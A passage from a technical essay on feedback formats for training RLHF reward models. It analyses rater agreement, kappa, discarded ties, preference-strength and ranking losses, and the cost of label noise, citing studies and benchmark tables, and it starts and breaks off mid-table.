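| DPO on collected preferences | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| DPO on converted scores | 8.61 | 32.6 | 47.7 |

The collected preferences gave a better policy on both comparison tests. On AlpacaEval the lead was 7.8 points, more than three times its standard error. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers who want to train on pairs should collect pairs rather than convert scores collected for another purpose.

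Better labels may not explain the preferences' whole lead. Bansal's study suggests that a judge may favour policies trained in its own format. The results fit this explanation, because the preferences had a large lead on the two tests that use comparisons and almost none on MT Bench, which uses scores. The evidence is thin, though, because MT Bench has only 80 conversations and the researchers also used it to decide which version of each policy to keep.

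Converting the scores also discarded information, which put them at a disadvantage. A fairer test would train one reward model on the original scores and another on the preferences, then use each to train a policy. The appendix reports a similar test using PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The policy trained with a reward model based on the HelpSteer2 scores got 49.3 on Arena Hard, while the policy trained with the best reward model got 58.6. But the first reward model was built on an older version of Llama, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format.

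Preference strength, which had seemed to help the reward models, made little difference to the policies. Those trained with the plain, margin and scaled versions of DPO scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard. The training algorithm mattered far more. When both used the best reward model, a policy trained with PPO scored 58.6 and one trained with REINFORCE, another reinforcement-learning algorithm, scored 85.0. A developer with a limited budget might have gained more from trying another algorithm than from improving the feedback format.

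### The claim that agreement is crucial

In the *HelpSteer2* paper, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA write that early experiments showed annotation quality, measured by agreement, to be crucial for training. They therefore had at least three annotators rate each response. They don't report the results of the early experiments.

The closest published evidence is a comparison with the original HelpSteer dataset from 2023, which had one annotator per response. The researchers trained the same base model, Llama 3 70B, on each dataset. On RewardBench it reached 66.1 with HelpSteer and 88.8 with HelpSteer2. This difference of 22.7 points is far too large to be chance, but the datasets differ in many other ways:

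| | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators per response | 1 | At least 3 |
| Source of responses | One 43-billion-parameter model | Several models and some human writers |
| Responses per prompt | 4 | 2 |
| Average response length | 497 characters | 1,493 characters |
| Typical prompt | Business task with a long document | Conversation with a chatbot |
| Correlation of verbosity with helpfulness | 0.26 | 0.06 |

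Any of these differences could have improved the RewardBench result. With several models writing the responses, for example, the reward model trains on a wider range of good and bad writing. The weaker link between verbosity and helpfulness also makes the model less likely to learn that longer responses are better. HelpSteer had only one annotator per response, so its agreement can't be calculated, and the comparison can't show how the RewardBench result changes as agreement rises.

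The results by category make the explanation even less certain. The model trained on HelpSteer scored slightly higher on ordinary chat (93.3 to 91.3) but much lower on difficult chat (59.7 to 80.3), safety (56.8 to 92.8) and reasoning (54.9 to 90.7). Noisy labels could produce this pattern if the ordinary chat pairs are easy enough to rank correctly despite the noise. Training on a narrow set of business prompts could also produce it, because the training data would include few other kinds of question.

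The researchers' view is plausible, and the filtering results from the later paper somewhat support it. But averaging three people's scores helps even if they agree no more than before, and the comparison can't separate that benefit from the benefit of higher agreement.

### Newer evidence

These studies used models that are now well out of date, and NVIDIA has stopped relying on RewardBench. Its paper *HelpSteer3-Preference* explains that the best reward models now exceed 95% on the test, which leaves little room to tell them apart. The paper also reports that the test sometimes reveals which response is correct. In the maths tasks, for instance, the correct and incorrect responses present their final answers in different styles.

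The newer dataset contains only preferences, so it can't be used to compare them with scores, but it does allow a rough look at agreement across subjects. Weighted kappa was highest for coding (0.897) and lowest for languages other than English (0.857). Among the reward models trained on parts of the dataset, the one trained on coding alone had the lowest overall result on RM-Bench, a harder replacement for RewardBench (73.5%), and the multilingual one had the highest (82.4%).

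The subsets differ in their prompts, annotators and size, so this doesn't show that agreement is harmful. For coding, the researchers offer a likely reason. They asked annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the benchmark's coding tasks test only correctness. The annotators may have agreed well about qualities that the benchmark doesn't measure.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) studies reward models for a simpler kind of score, such as a thumbs-up, which a user gives to one response without seeing an alternative. The researchers took an existing set of preference pairs and relabelled each preferred response as 1 and each rejected one as 0. They split up the pairs so that no two responses in the new data shared a prompt. They then trained one reward model on the original pairs and another on the separate labels, and tested how well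 each predicted preferences in Anthropic's test data on helpfulness.

The reward model trained on pairs was more accurate, but its lead shrank as the training data grew and became marginal above 100,000 samples. Since both sets of labels came from the same human judgments, rater agreement can't explain the lead. The experiment doesn't test whether people judge differently when they see only one response, which Bansal's study examined. It does suggest that a format's advantage in a small dataset may not last in a large one, which is relevant to NVIDIA's 2024 comparison because it had fewer than 7,000 training pairs.

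## Finding out where a gain in agreement comes from

When a developer reports that a new feedback format raised agreement, other things have often changed too. The new study may have used different responses, given raters fewer answers to choose from, or left out awkward ratings. Each of these changes can raise agreement without making raters' judgments more accurate. To estimate their effect, a developer can apply them one at a time to the ratings collected under the old format and recalculate agreement after each.

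| Possible source of the gain | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Easier items | Compare the formats on the same items, or at the same level of difficulty |
| Discarded ties or outliers | Recalculate agreement with every answer included |
| Fewer answer options | Merge the old answers into the new options |
| Corrected personal scales | Standardise each rater's old scores |
| Less random error | Show raters some items twice, and compare their answers with careful expert labels |
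| A cue that all raters follow | Measure agreement where the cue is no help, such as on responses of equal length |

### Easier items

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give two examples of paired summaries of Reddit posts. In one pair, both summaries were about whether to spend a road trip revisiting childhood places or seeing new ones, and the votes split 11 to 11. In the other pair, about dating a married man, one summary included a sentence that made little sense, and all 22 votes went to the clearer one. Two voters picked at random would agree 48% of the time on the first pair and 100% of the time on the second, although the format was the same. Gooding and Mansoor attribute such differences largely to the gap in quality between the two summaries.

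The summaries come from an early OpenAI study of RLHF. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports how often the researchers agreed with each other on comparisons of different difficulty. They agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two summaries that the same policy had written with high randomness. They agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest, between a summary from a less trained model and one written by a person. Agreement reached about 95% when they discussed the comparisons, but their answers were then no longer independent.

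The labelers hired by the researchers agreed with each other 72% of the time across the training data. On comparisons that several labelers had judged, taking the most common answer of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The 77% measures agreement with the researchers, not between labelers, a distinction that Gooding and Mansoor's summary of the study blurs. It is better evidence of quality than agreement between labelers because the researchers were an outside standard.

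These figures show how much the choice of items can matter. Suppose a developer tests the old format on equal numbers of hard and easy comparisons, and the new one on a set that is four-fifths easy. If the format makes no difference at all, agreement still rises:

old: 0.5 × 65% + 0.5 × 80% = 72.5%

new: 0.2 × 65% + 0.8 × 80% = 77%

The simplest safeguard is to use the same items for both formats. If it is too late for that, the developer can calculate agreement separately for hard and easy items, then average the results with the same weights for each format. The developer should sort the items by something other than the votes, such as which models wrote the responses, because calling an item easy when raters agreed on it makes the comparison circular. A gain that comes from easier items can make the training data worse, since easy pairs may teach a reward model less.

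### Discarded answers

Suppose five raters compare each pair of responses by tossing a coin, and the developer keeps the three answers that are most alike. At least three of the five answers always match because there are only two options, so agreement among the remaining answers is 100%. Kappa is 1, since the remaining labels are split about evenly between the two options. Before filtering, two raters agreed only half the time. Filtering raised agreement, but the labels are still random and contain no information about the responses.

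Now suppose that each rater independently picks the better response 70% of the time. Two raters then agree on 58% of pairs, and the same filter again raises agreement to 100%. The remaining label is correct for 84% of pairs, but only because it is the majority vote of all five raters. Discarding the dissenting answers didn't change any labels. NVIDIA's filter for the HelpSteer2 preferences worked in a similar way, although its raters were certainly not answering at random.

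One way to measure how much agreement a filter creates is to shuffle each rater's answers among the items and run the filter again. Any agreement above chance in the shuffled data comes from the filter alone. Another way is to add a rater whose answers play no part in the filtering. That rater would match the surviving labels 50% of the time in the coin example and 63% of the time in the second example, even though the filter produces perfect agreement in both.

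Dropping ties has a similar effect. Suppose two raters compare 100 pairs and may answer "equal":

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both choose the same response | 50 |
| They choose opposite responses | 10 |
| Both answer "equal" | 10 |
| Only one answers "equal" | 30 |

The two raters agree on 60 of the 100 pairs. If the developer drops every pair that either rater called equal, they agree on 50 of the remaining 60, or 83%. A report should therefore state how many pairs it excluded. Stiennon and colleagues explain that they left out comparisons where the labeler or the researcher was indifferent, so their figures for agreement between labelers and researchers cover only the pairs on which both had a preference.

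Some developers also discard weak preferences before training. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, say that Meta collected four levels of preference for Llama 3, from "marginally better" to "significantly better", then treated the top two levels as the same and discarded pairs rated at the other two. Measured agreement would probably be higher on the remaining pairs than on all the pairs the annotators judged.

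### Fewer answer options

Suppose two raters compare ten pairs of responses on a seven-option scale, from −3 (A is much better) through 0 (a tie) to 3 (B is much better). Neither rater happens to use the tie:

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | −3 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Rater 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 1 |

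The two raters give exactly the same answer for only two of the ten pairs (3 and 8), so raw agreement is 20%. If the developer merges the answers into "A is better" and "B is better", the raters agree on the first eight pairs, and raw agreement rises to 80% even though neither rater has changed their judgment of any pair.

Kappa doesn't correct for this. On the seven options, the raters match 20% of the time, which is the rate expected by chance, so kappa is 0. On two options, they match 80% of the time and would match 52% of the time by chance, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.58. When one rater chooses 2 and the other chooses 3, kappa counts a complete disagreement on the seven-option scale but a match after merging.

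Quadratic-weighted kappa gives credit for near misses. On the original answers the average squared difference is 2.3, against 6.46 expected by chance:

weighted kappa = 1 − 2.3 / 6.46 = 0.64

The same judgments can therefore appear to show a large gain from merging (0 to 0.58) or a slight loss (0.64 to 0.58), depending on the statistic. A fair comparison of a seven-option format with a forced choice requires merging the seven options first and then using the same statistic for both.

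The merged labels also contain less information. Both raters thought B was clearly better in pair 1 and only slightly better in pair 3, but a reward model trained on the merged labels would receive the same label for both pairs.

### Personal scales and random error

If the old format used scores, some of the disagreement may come from some raters being harsher than others. The developer can correct for this without collecting new ratings by standardising each rater's scores, as the translation researchers did. If that closes most of the gap in agreement with the new format, the developer could keep the scores and standardise them.

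A new format may also make the question easier to answer consistently. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labelers had to choose the best of four summaries that often had different faults, such as an inaccuracy in one and repetition in another. Even careful labelers, including the researchers, found it hard to weigh these faults consistently. The researchers recommended asking less ambiguous questions where possible, instead of only averaging more answers. They suggested that two people who disagree about which problem in a summary is worst may still agree that the problem the other person picked is real.

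Asking raters to confirm that a problem exists, instead of deciding which problem matters most, would probably raise agreement, but partly because the task is easier. The developer may need the harder judgment to choose between two responses.

Showing raters some items twice helps to separate a drop in random error from the other sources of a gain in agreement. If raters guess less under the new format, they should agree more often with their own earlier answers as well as with each other. But a shared cue would have the same effect, since a rater who always picks the longer response is perfectly consistent. Comparing the ratings with careful expert labels can help to tell the two apart, as long as the experts don't follow the same cue.

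### Putting the checks together

Suppose a developer reports 40% agreement on a seven-option scale and 78% on a forced choice. Recalculating the old figure might give these results (the numbers are invented):

| Ratings | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Old format, as reported | 40% |
| Old format, only pairs that the new study also used | 45% |
| Old format, ties removed as well | 48% |
| Old format, merged into two options as well | 73% |
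| New format, on the same pairs | 78% |

Of the reported 38-point gain, 33 points appear in the old ratings without any change of format. If 400 pairs remain, the standard error of the final 5-point difference is about 3 points, so even that difference could be due to chance. The amount attributed to each step depends on the order in which the developer applies the steps, so the total of 33 is more informative than its parts.

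The merged answers are also only an estimate of what the raters would have picked if forced to choose, because the format can change their judgment, as Bansal's study suggested. A small remaining gain is a reason to compare the formats using the same raters and items, but not enough reason to switch.

### Using the strength of a preference

A forced choice might still be worth having if the detail it removes has little value for training. To find out, Liu and colleagues trained reward models with a loss that keeps the detail by turning each answer into a target probability Z. For instance, "B is better" can become 1, "B is slightly better" 0.75, "the same" 0.5, and the answers favouring A 0.25 and 0. The loss is:

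loss = −Z × ln σ(r(B) − r(A)) − (1 − Z) × ln σ(r(A) − r(B))

When Z is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. If a rater says egg answer B is slightly better, Z is 0.75, and with the reward model's gap at 0.8 as before, the loss is 0.75 × 0.37 + 0.25 × 1.17 = 0.57. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals Z, here at a gap of ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.1. A label of "better" would keep pushing the gap wider, while a tie would pull it towards zero. The developer can therefore train on ties instead of dropping them.

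The theory behind this loss assumes that the average answer is right on any scale. If 80% of people prefer B, the average value of Z should be 0.8 whether raters have two options or five. Under a forced choice, 80% of raters answer 1 and 20% answer 0. If they can also declare a tie, 60% might answer 1 and 40% might answer 0.5, which has the same average:

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

But the individual labels are now closer to that average, so their variance falls from 0.16 to 0.06. Forcing a choice is like making each rater who sees a tie toss a coin, which adds noise but no information.

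Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this argument using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random noise. A lower value gives a tighter limit on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. They show that a finer scale never has a higher Rademacher complexity than a forced choice, provided the average answers are right. This result concerns an upper limit, so it doesn't guarantee a better reward model in any particular case.

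In this example, two raters agree 68% of the time under the forced choice (0.8² + 0.2²) but 52% of the time when they can declare a tie (0.6² + 0.4²). A developer who chose the format with higher raw agreement would therefore pick the forced choice, even though its labels are noisier.

The assumption about averages is the weak point, because real raters may avoid the ends of a scale or care about different qualities when the options change. Liu and colleagues propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response. This would give the label a definite meaning, but annotators may not be good at estimating such percentages.

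### What finer answers added in training

To test the theory, Liu and colleagues trained two small language models from 2024 as reward models. They didn't collect new answers from people. They took about 77,000 existing preference pairs and had a much larger reward model estimate the probability that each response was better. They then drew random labels from that probability on scales with two, three or five levels, and also trained on the probability itself. The five levels had targets of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each reward model ranked correctly, averaged over five training runs:

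| Labels | Llama, similar pairs | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, similar pairs | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 93.3 | 76.7 | 93.7 | 82.4 |
| Three levels | 93.6 | 80.2 | 93.8 | 85.8 |
| Five levels | 93.7 | 81.0 | 93.7 | 85.8 |
| Exact probability | 93.8 | 81.9 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

The scale made almost no difference on new pairs from the same dataset. On RewardBench, whose pairs come from other sources, adding a tie option to the forced choice raised both models' scores by about 3.5 points. Going from three levels to five added 0.8 points for Llama and nothing for Gemma. A developer who tested only on pairs like the training data would have missed the benefit.

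Human raters might not produce the same gain. The simulation drew its labels so that the averages were right by design, and human labels may not meet that condition. The larger reward model also led the RewardBench ranking at the time, and finer labels passed on more of what it had learned. A person who clicks "slightly better" may not have such a precise probability in mind. The gain was smaller in NVIDIA's human data, where preference strength improved the best reward model slightly and the DPO policies hardly at all.

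Liu and colleagues also varied the share of ties while keeping the total at 32,768 pairs. With 25%, 50% or 75% ties, both models scored 0.4 to 1.7 points higher on similar pairs than with no ties. The changes on RewardBench ranged from −1.2 to +1.7 points. Training only on ties failed completely, as one would expect, because a reward model can fit them all by giving every response the same score. The researchers conclude that some ties help, but their RewardBench results are too mixed to confirm this.

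*RENEW* (2026) tested ties in a less closely related setting, using simulated preferences to train world models, which predict how an environment such as a maze will change. Including ties with a target of 0.5 again made little difference to the models' errors, and the effect was inconsistent. Discarding ties may therefore do little harm to training in some cases, even though it makes agreement figures misleading.

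Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object to choosing values such as 0.75 by hand. Their method learns from the data how large a reward gap each answer represents. On a five-option scale, for example, training might place the boundaries between answers at gaps of −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2. The egg pair's gap of 0.8 then falls in the "B is slightly better" range, and the chance of that answer is:

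σ(2 − 0.8) − σ(0.5 − 0.8) = 0.77 − 0.43 = 0.34

The model also gives a 23% chance to "B is much better" and 21% to a tie, so under this model raters can disagree even when they all see the same gap. Training adjusts the rewards and the boundaries together to make the recorded answers as likely as possible. Afsharrad and colleagues report that this method matched or beat the margin, scaled and soft-target losses on several benchmarks. It predicted the strength of a preference to within one level about 85% of the time, a lenient measure because neighbouring answers count as correct.

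### Ranking more than two responses

A ranking also gives more detail than a forced choice. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) compared policies trained on the best of five responses, or on the best two in order, with policies trained on pairs. A reward model, rather than people, ranked the responses. Since it gives the same response the same score every time, there was no disagreement between raters to reduce. The experiment therefore tests the value of the extra detail separately from any effect on agreement.

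One of their losses extends the Bradley-Terry model to larger sets. The chance of picking a response is e^r for that response divided by the sum of e^r over all of them. If a third egg answer had a reward of 0, the chance of picking B as the best would be:

e^1.2 / (e^1.2 + e^0.4 + e^0) = 3.32 / 5.81 = 0.57

Another loss, called Mallows-RMJ, assumes that choices depend only on the order of the responses and not on how far apart their rewards are. The table gives win rates on Arena Hard for policies based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with two different AI judges:

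| Feedback | Loss | GPT-4.1-mini as judge | GPT-5-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst of five | DPO | 32.6 | 25.9 |
| Best of five | Extended Bradley-Terry | 35.6 | 25.1 |
| Top two of five | Extended Bradley-Terry | 35.8 | 24.9 |
| Best and worst of five | Mallows-RMJ | 36.5 | 27.4 |
| Best of five | Mallows-RMJ | 36.3 | 25.4 |
| Top two of five | Mallows-RMJ | 37.2 | 25.8 |

With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the policy trained on the top two responses with Mallows-RMJ beat DPO by 4.6 points. Most of that lead came from the loss. Mallows-RMJ scored 36.5 when trained on the same pairs as DPO, which was already about 3.9 points above DPO. Using the top two responses instead of pairs added only 0.7 points, well within the margin of error of roughly 2 points on each result. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the lead over DPO disappeared, and the best policy was one trained on pairs.

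Response length may explain some of the gains on another test, AlpacaEval 2. The policy trained on the top two responses with Mallows-RMJ had a win rate of 53.0%, against 40.2% for DPO. After an adjustment for length, the win rates were 42.0% and 41.2%.

Rankings can also do worse than a single pair if the developer handles them badly. When Tang and Feng split the top-two rankings into all the pairs they implied and trained with DPO, the Arena Hard result with GPT-4.1-mini fell to 29.6, and training took 11.5 hours instead of 1.5. Ranking more of the five responses didn't help much. Under Mallows-RMJ, the win rate was 37.2 for the top two, 37.7 for the top three and 37.4 for the top four. Tang and Feng suggest that longer rankings add noise because the lower places are harder to tell apart. That is plausible for human raters, but testing it would require them to rank the same responses more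 than once.

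## Working out what random rater error costs

A new feedback format is easiest to justify if it raises agreement only by reducing random error, the mistakes each rater makes independently of the others. Even then, it may not be worth its price, because a developer can also make up for random error by collecting more labels, and a short calculation shows how many more are needed.

### From error rate to kappa

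Suppose that every pair has one better response, and that each rater picks the wrong one with probability e. Two raters agree when they are both right or both wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

If the developer shuffles the order of the responses, the better one comes first about half the time, and raters would match on 50% of pairs by chance. Kappa then has a simple form:

kappa = (agreement − 0.5) / 0.5 = (1 − 2e)²

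With an error rate of 10%, raters agree on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of pairs, and kappa is 0.8² = 0.64. The developer can also estimate the error rate from the agreement rate. Stiennon's labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.44 and an error rate of about 17%. The 17% estimate counts all disagreement as error, so it is too high if some labelers wanted different things from a summary.

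### How many more labels a developer needs

In 1988, Angluin and Laird worked out how many labels a learner needs when some of them are wrong. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, proves their result by looking at how often a model disagrees with the noisy labels:

disagreement with noisy labels = e + (1 − 2e) × true error rate

If 20% of labels are wrong at random, a reward model that misranks 10% of pairs will disagree with 26% of the labels, and one that misranks 20% will disagree with 32%. The better model still looks better, but by 6 points instead of 10. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a difference 0.6 times as large takes 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many labels.

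The full result gives a number of labels that is always enough:

labels = 2 / (a² × (1 − 2e)²) × ln(2N / d)

Here N is the number of models the learner can choose from, a is the highest true error rate the developer will accept, and d is the acceptable chance of ending up with a worse model. The proof assumes that every label has the same chance of being wrong, that mistakes are independent, and that the developer knows an upper limit, below 50%, on that chance. It also assumes that one of the N models makes no mistakes and that the learner picks the model that disagrees with the fewest labels. If N is infinite, a measure of the models' complexity replaces ln N, but the term (1 − 2e)² stays.

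This only shows that so many labels are enough. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves that, in the worst case, quantum learners need a number of labels that grows by the same factor. A quantum learner can do anything an ordinary one can, so this also holds for every ordinary training method.

Since (1 − 2e)² is also kappa, the number of labels needed is proportional to 1/kappa:

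| Error rate | Agreement | Kappa | Labels needed, compared with error-free labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 82% | 0.64 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 68% | 0.36 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 58% | 0.16 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 52% | 0.04 | 25 times |
| 45% | 50.5% | 0.01 | 100 times |

The table is a rough guide to the effect of rater error because reward models don't meet all the assumptions. Developers train them with the Bradley-Terry loss instead of counting disagreements, and no neural network ranks every pair correctly.

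### The break-even price

Suppose a new format raises agreement from 72% to 77%. Kappa rises from 0.44 to 0.54, a ratio of 1.23, so 10,000 labels in the new format are worth about 12,300 in the old one. If an old label costs $1, the developer should pay up to $1.23 for a new one. If raters need 60 seconds per pair under the old format and 80 under the new one, the cost per label rises by a third, and the developer would do better to keep the old format and collect more labels.

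The same five-point gain in agreement is worth more when agreement is low. Going from 55% to 60% doubles kappa, from 0.10 to 0.20, so the developer could pay twice as much per label. Going from 90% to 95% raises kappa from 0.80 to 0.90, so the developer could pay only 12.5% more.

A small pilot study can't measure the break-even price precisely. With 400 pairs per format, the five-point difference again has a standard error of about 3 points. The true gain could plausibly be between −1 and 11 points, so the new format could be worth anything from slightly less than the old one to 50% more.

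The extra labels should normally go to new pairs. If three raters with a 17% error rate judge the same pair, their majority vote is wrong about 7.5% of the time. By the formula, that vote is worth about 1.6 single labels, but it takes three labels to produce. Labelling three different pairs is better value as long as extra prompts and responses are cheap.

How much 23% more labels would improve a reward model depends on the dataset. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) cite an estimate by Stiennon's team that doubling their dataset raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%. An increase of 23% is about 0.3 of a doubling, so it would add only about 0.3%. Shen and colleagues found larger gains on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, where each doubling added between 2.4% and 4.7% on average, depending on the model. At that rate, 23% more labels would add about 0.7% to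 1.4%. On RewardBench, larger datasets often didn't help at all, so a reward model may need something other than more labels or more reliable ones.

### Experiments that flip labels

Researchers can test the cost of random error directly by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in some pairs before training. Shen and colleagues did this with four public datasets and four language models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The table shows how much of its best accuracy each reward model kept when they flipped 30% of the labels:

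| Dataset | Share of best accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 79–93% |
| UltraFeedback | 93–95% |
| LMSYS Arena preferences | 92–95% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 85–94% |

They conclude that flipping labels has no effect on performance until 30% to 40% of them are wrong. Their own figures suggest a larger effect, because a reward model that guesses would be right half the time. If the best accuracy were 70%, a model that kept 90% of it would score 63%, losing 7 of the 20 points above guessing. A model that kept 79%, the lowest result in the table, would score 55% and lose about three-quarters of those points.

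According to the formula, flipping 30% of labels is like keeping only 16% of them, since (1 − 0.6)² is 0.16, even if the dataset already contains random mistakes. Shen and colleagues found that most of the datasets needed only 10% to 25% of their data to reach 95% of the best accuracy, while PKU-SafeRLHF needed at least half. The results for UltraFeedback and LMSYS are therefore about what one would expect. Those for HH-RLHF are worse, perhaps because a neural network can memorise wrong labels, which the theory leaves out.

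The reward models also became less confident as more labels were flipped, with the predicted chance that the preferred response would win moving towards 50%. This follows from the Bradley-Terry loss. If 95% of raters prefer egg answer B, the loss is lowest when the reward gap is about 2.9. After the researchers flip 30% of the labels at random, B wins only 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 68% of the time, and the best gap falls to about 0.75. The reward model still ranks B first, so its accuracy doesn't change, but the smaller gap may affect a policy that learns from the size of the reward.

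Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how label errors affect policies. They needed to know which labels were wrong, so they treated the judgments of one large reward model as the truth. This "gold" reward model labelled pairs of responses that a small language model had written when summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. They corrupted some of the labels and trained the small model on the resulting data with DPO. They then used the gold reward model to compare the small model's responses before and after DPO.

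Adding 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by 30 points, the drop cited in the abstract, only when more than 40% of the labels were already wrong. Below 30%, the same increase lowered it by less than 10 points. Even with 45% of labels wrong, the trained policy beat the original model more than half the time. It did worse than the original only when the labels were completely random.

The two studies seem to disagree about how much noise matters, but they measured different things:

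| | Shen and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Reward model | Policy, using DPO |
| Labels before flipping | Existing preferences, with unknown errors | Error-free by definition |
| Measure | Share of best accuracy kept | Win rate against the original model |

Their starting points differ too. If 20% of the labels in one of Shen's datasets were already wrong, flipping 30% at random would bring the total to 38%, since some flips would correct existing mistakes. Shen's 30% condition could therefore be close to the range where Gao's policies began to deteriorate quickly.

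Both sets of results roughly match the shape the formula predicts. Going from 10% to 20% wrong labels multiplies the number of labels needed by 1.8, while going from 30% to 40% multiplies it by 4. Moving from 72% to 77% agreement lowers the error rate from about 17% to 13%, where the curve is still fairly flat. If Gao's results carried over, this reduction would raise the win rate by less than about 4 points.

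### Mistakes that depend on the pair

Raters make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, show that the Bradley-Terry model can describe these mistakes. They assume that each response has a true value, each rater misjudges it by a random amount, and the difference between the two misjudgments follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve. A rater then picks the better response with probability σ(gap), where the gap is the difference between the two true values. She is wrong 48% of the time when the gap is 0.1, 31% when it is 0.8, and 5% when it is 3.

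When mistakes cluster like this, agreement makes labels look more accurate than they are. Suppose raters are wrong on 5% of easy pairs and 45% of hard ones, and the dataset has equal numbers of each. The average error rate is 25%. Kappa is the average of 0.9² and 0.1², or 0.41. A developer who assumed that all pairs were equally hard would infer an error rate of 18% from that kappa.

Clustered rater mistakes can also change which reward model fits the labels best. With random flips, each pair a reward model misranks adds the same expected disagreement with the labels. In this example, misranking a hard pair adds only 1 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.1, while misranking an easy one adds 0.9. A reward model that misranks 20% of the pairs, all hard, therefore adds 2 percentage points of disagreement, while one that misranks 5%, all easy, adds 4.5. Training would favour the first model even though it misranks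 four times as many pairs, and collecting more labels wouldn't change that.

Artificial random flips are less harmful than real mistakes in this respect, but more harmful in another, because they also mislabel obvious pairs, which careful people rarely do. A mistake on a close pair may do little harm if the two responses are almost equally good.

Gao and colleagues tested this by comparing random flips with two kinds of noise that fell mostly on close pairs. At the same overall error rate, all three did about the same harm. Removing pairs with similar gold rewards improved the policies when mistakes clustered on close pairs, even at a setting that discarded more than half of the data, but it didn't help with random flips. Developers have no gold reward model, so they would have to estimate which pairs are close.

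Mistakes that follow a rule seem to do far more damage than random ones. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, simulated such mistakes by scoring each pair on features such as response length, then flipping every pair whose score passed a cut-off. They trained a small language model with DPO on a version of Anthropic's data in which the preferred responses are much better than the rejected ones. When they flipped 10% of the pairs, the win rate against the original model fell from 87% to 34%. In Gao's study, flipping the same share at random lowered the win rate by less than 10 points, though the two studies used different data, models and judges.

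The effect was smaller on UltraFeedback, where the win rate fell from 67% to 60%. It then rose to about 65% when the researchers flipped 30% of the labels, so these win rates are not very precise. Accuracy on clean test pairs fell steadily, from 68% with no added flips to 52% with 40% flipped.

Mistakes like these are harmful because a neural network can learn the rule behind them. More labels wouldn't help, because anyone following the rule would mislabel the same pairs. The break-even calculation wouldn't reveal the problem, since shared mistakes don't lower kappa.

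### The claim that 39% of HH-RLHF labels are wrong

Some estimates of the error rate in real datasets are high. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 39% for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. If these errors were random, two raters would agree on only about 52% of pairs, and the developer would need about 20 times as many labels as with error-free ones.

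The estimate comes from Cleanlab, a program that compares labels with a classifier's predictions and flags the labels that are probably wrong. It flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples. Pan and colleagues don't describe the classifier, and a poor one would disagree with many correct labels.

Another problem is that Pan's team apparently labelled the two responses in each pair separately, one as good and one as bad. Gao and colleagues count about 161,000 training pairs in the same data, half the number of samples Pan's team reports. But a response can lose a comparison and still be good. Egg answer A, "eight minutes", loses to the fuller answer, though it would beat a reply that gave no time. A classifier that sees answer A alone might reasonably call it good, and Cleanlab could then flag the label as an error even though the rater made the right choice.

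The team's results for other datasets fit this explanation. Their estimates are between 1% and 6% for the three datasets from which they took ratings of single responses, and 48% for SHP, which, like HH-RLHF, consists of comparisons.

Direct evidence also suggests that 39% is too high. Gao and colleagues cite research in which AI judges disagreed with the preferences in Anthropic's data only 28% to 30% of the time. If 39% of those preferences were random mistakes, even a perfect judge would disagree with 39% of them. The estimate could be right only if the AI judges made many of the same mistakes as the human raters.

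### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Developers can also change the loss so that wrong labels do less harm. The simplest correction is label smoothing, which uses the soft-target loss from the previous section with the same target for every pair. If developers expect 20% of labels to be wrong, they set the target for the preferred response to 0.8.

A second correction, called robust DPO or rDPO, rescales the loss so that noisy labels have the same effect on average as clean ones would. A third builds the mistakes into the model of the rater. If p is the predicted chance that the recorded winner is really better, and e is the chance that someone recorded the wrong winner, the loss is:

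loss = −ln[(1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p)]

Xu and colleagues compare these methods by how strongly one label pushes the rewards apart. The table works this out for an error rate of 20%, first for a label that the model expected (p = 0.95) and then for one that surprised it (p = 0.05):

| Loss | Push from an expected label | Push from a surprising label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.05 | 0.95 |
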